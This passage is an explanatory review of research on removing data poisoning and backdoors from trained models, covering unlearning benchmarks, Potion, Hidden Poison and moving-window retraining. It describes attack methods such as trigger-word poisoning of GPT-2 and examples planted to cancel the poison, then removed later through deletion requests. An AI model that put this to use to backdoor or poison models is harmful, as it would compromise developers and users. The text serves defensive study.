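A developer who has found the poison can do more than fine-tune on clean data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested seven methods. Two continue training the whole network on clean data, two retrain only its last layers, and three use the poisoned examples themselves, including NegGrad+, which minimises

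$$\beta \cdot (\text{average loss on clean examples}) - (1-\beta)\cdot(\text{average loss on poisoned examples})$$

so that the model keeps doing well on clean data while getting worse at reproducing the poisoned labels. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and allowed it up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. They considered this limit generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money. They tested the methods on ResNet-18, an image network trained on 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews.

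#### Poison that lowers overall accuracy

One attack altered pictures slightly so that the network would make more mistakes of every kind. The table gives the network's accuracy on clean test pictures after ten passes through the data. The original training used 100 passes.

| Repair | Accuracy with 750 poisoned pictures | Accuracy with 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
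| Continue training on the clean pictures | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to disagree with the old network on poisoned pictures | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continue training the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Reset the last layers and train them again | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Increase the loss on the poisoned pictures, alone or as in NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Start again, with the same ten passes | 89.2% | 89.2% |

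Continuing to train on clean pictures recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy in one case and 87% in the other, so the paper's title is too sweeping for this attack. But retraining from scratch worked better with the same amount of computing, so Pawelczyk and colleagues saw no point in continuing to train the poisoned network. Four of the other methods left the network less accurate than doing nothing, and two of those reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

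#### Poison aimed at particular inputs

None of the seven methods removed the targeted attacks. An attacker had altered some of the image network's training pictures so that the network would misclassify a few chosen test images. Continued training on clean data kept the network accurate but hardly changed its answers for those images. Increasing the loss on the poisoned pictures weakened the attack but lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

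For GPT-2, the poison was up to 355 film reviews that mentioned "Disney" and had false labels. The fine-tuned model then misclassified other reviews containing the word. Methods that had worked on a different kind of poison in GPT-2 failed on this one, and success with images didn't carry over to text. A developer therefore couldn't choose a method based on its results with other kinds of poison or data.

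#### A check that doesn't depend on bad behaviour

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a way to measure whether any influence remained, even if the model behaved normally. Before training, a tester adds a faint random pattern **ξ** to each of a few hundred pictures and keeps a record of the patterns. These patterns barely affect accuracy, but they leave a trace in the parameters. After the repair, the tester takes each original picture and calculates **g**, the change to its pixels that would increase the model's loss fastest. The score for that picture is

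$$I = \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\xi}}{\varepsilon\,\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}$$

where ε is the strength of the pattern. If the model had never seen the patterns, the scores would average about zero. An average clearly above zero means that some of the influence is still there.

Every method left a measurable trace of the planted patterns. The method that did best on pictures adds random noise during further training, and it cut accuracy on film reviews by about ten points. A developer can use the test to check whether a repair method works in a laboratory, but not whether a particular attacker's poison has gone, because the tester has to plant the patterns before training.

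#### Why the poison was hard to shift

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggested that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary ones do, so a brief repair is too short to reverse the change. In a simpler model that used features from ResNet-18, they found that deleting poisoned examples and retraining shifted the parameters more than deleting the same number of random clean ones. That fits with attackers choosing examples to have as large an effect as possible. It also means that an unlearning method can pass a test on ordinary deletions, such as privacy requests, and still fail on poisoned examples.

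The paper's current version, from January 2026, still finds that these methods "provide limited benefit over retraining", though it reports some signs of promise. A separate test, *MUBox* (2025), reported better results for false labels. It used the same type of network and the same pictures, with 2,500 or 5,000 poisoned examples, and again assumed that the developer had identified them all. The best method for false labels used the LASSO penalty, which pushes many parameters to zero and so resembles pruning. Another method handled 2,500 examples but damaged the network's accuracy when removing 5,000. Success against backdoors also depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings.

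### Repair with an incomplete list

In practice, a developer is likely to find only some of the poison. Retraining is then no longer the standard that other methods try to match, because the poisoned examples still in the data teach the new model the same trigger, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. If an attacker had planted 500 documents in a language model's training text and the developer found 200, the remaining 300 would be more than the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the developer would pay for a second training run and still have a backdoored model.

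Repairing the existing model can work better, because the known poisoned examples reveal which parameters the backdoor uses. The method that Schoepf and Foster built on estimates how important each parameter is to those examples and to the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters that are far more important to the poisoned examples. Poisoned examples that the developer missed also lose their effect, but only if they share a trigger with the ones already found. This approach would do nothing about a second backdoor that the developer hadn't discovered. Schoepf and Foster's version removed poison more effectively than the original method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

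Deleting only some of an attacker's data can even set off an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who plants poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect. The trained model behaves normally, so testers don't notice the attack. The attacker then asks the company to delete the cancelling examples, perhaps as a privacy request, and the attack takes effect when the company retrains the model.

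This could happen in a word-counting filter. Suppose the attacker gets 500 emails containing the rare word into the training data, 100 of them spam and 400 harmless ones that the user accepts as legitimate. The word's raw score is then about 0.20. If the filter forgets the 400 harmless emails, the score jumps to 0.83. The attack works because the filter subtracts those emails' contribution exactly.

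### Whether a backdoor can be removed without starting again

Experiments show that a learned backdoor can sometimes be removed without retraining the model from the start, contrary to what some people claim. Exact subtraction removes poison from models made of counts, and *Fine-Pruning* eliminated most of the targeted backdoors it was tried on. A developer who has recovered the trigger, for instance with a scanner, can also train the network to give correct answers when the trigger is present.

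The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that no method that takes little computation has worked on every kind of poison in neural networks. A method that removes one attack may fail on the next, and developers usually can't tell whether it has worked. If they know the trigger, they can test the repaired model on inputs that contain it. Otherwise they can only repeat their original checks, which the model may pass because the repair has hidden the backdoor without removing it. Retraining on data that certainly contains no poison avoids this uncertainty, but few developers who train on material from strangers can be certain their data is clean.

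### Poison that expires

In some systems of the early 2010s, poisoned data could drop out of the training set without anyone finding it. Suppose a mail service retrains its filter from scratch at the end of each month on the last three months of mail. Attack emails that arrive in January affect the filters trained at the end of January, February and March. The filter trained at the end of April uses only mail from February onwards, so the January emails no longer have a direct effect. The backbone traffic detector used a one-week window, so its old data dropped out even sooner.

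An attacker can get round this by continuing to send poison. If 100 emails are enough to poison a window of 10,000, he has to send about 100 for every 10,000 that arrive, for as long as he wants the effect to last. This makes the attack more work and gives the operator more chances to notice it. But the window also makes new poison more effective, as Kloft and Laskov showed, because there is no large store of old data to offset it.

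Discarding poisoned data doesn't remove its influence if the old model helps to train the new one. In the Boiling Frog attack, each slightly poisoned detector filtered the traffic used to train the next one, so the early chaff still had an effect after it had left the training data. A spam filter that labels part of its own training mail can pass on its mistakes in the same way. "Retraining" a neural network from its old parameters doesn't help either, because that is only fine-tuning.

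Moving windows suited spam filters and traffic detectors, which received new data every day. Researchers usually trained image networks on a fixed collection that they downloaded once and used for years, so a mislabelled picture stayed in the data through every retraining until somebody noticed it.
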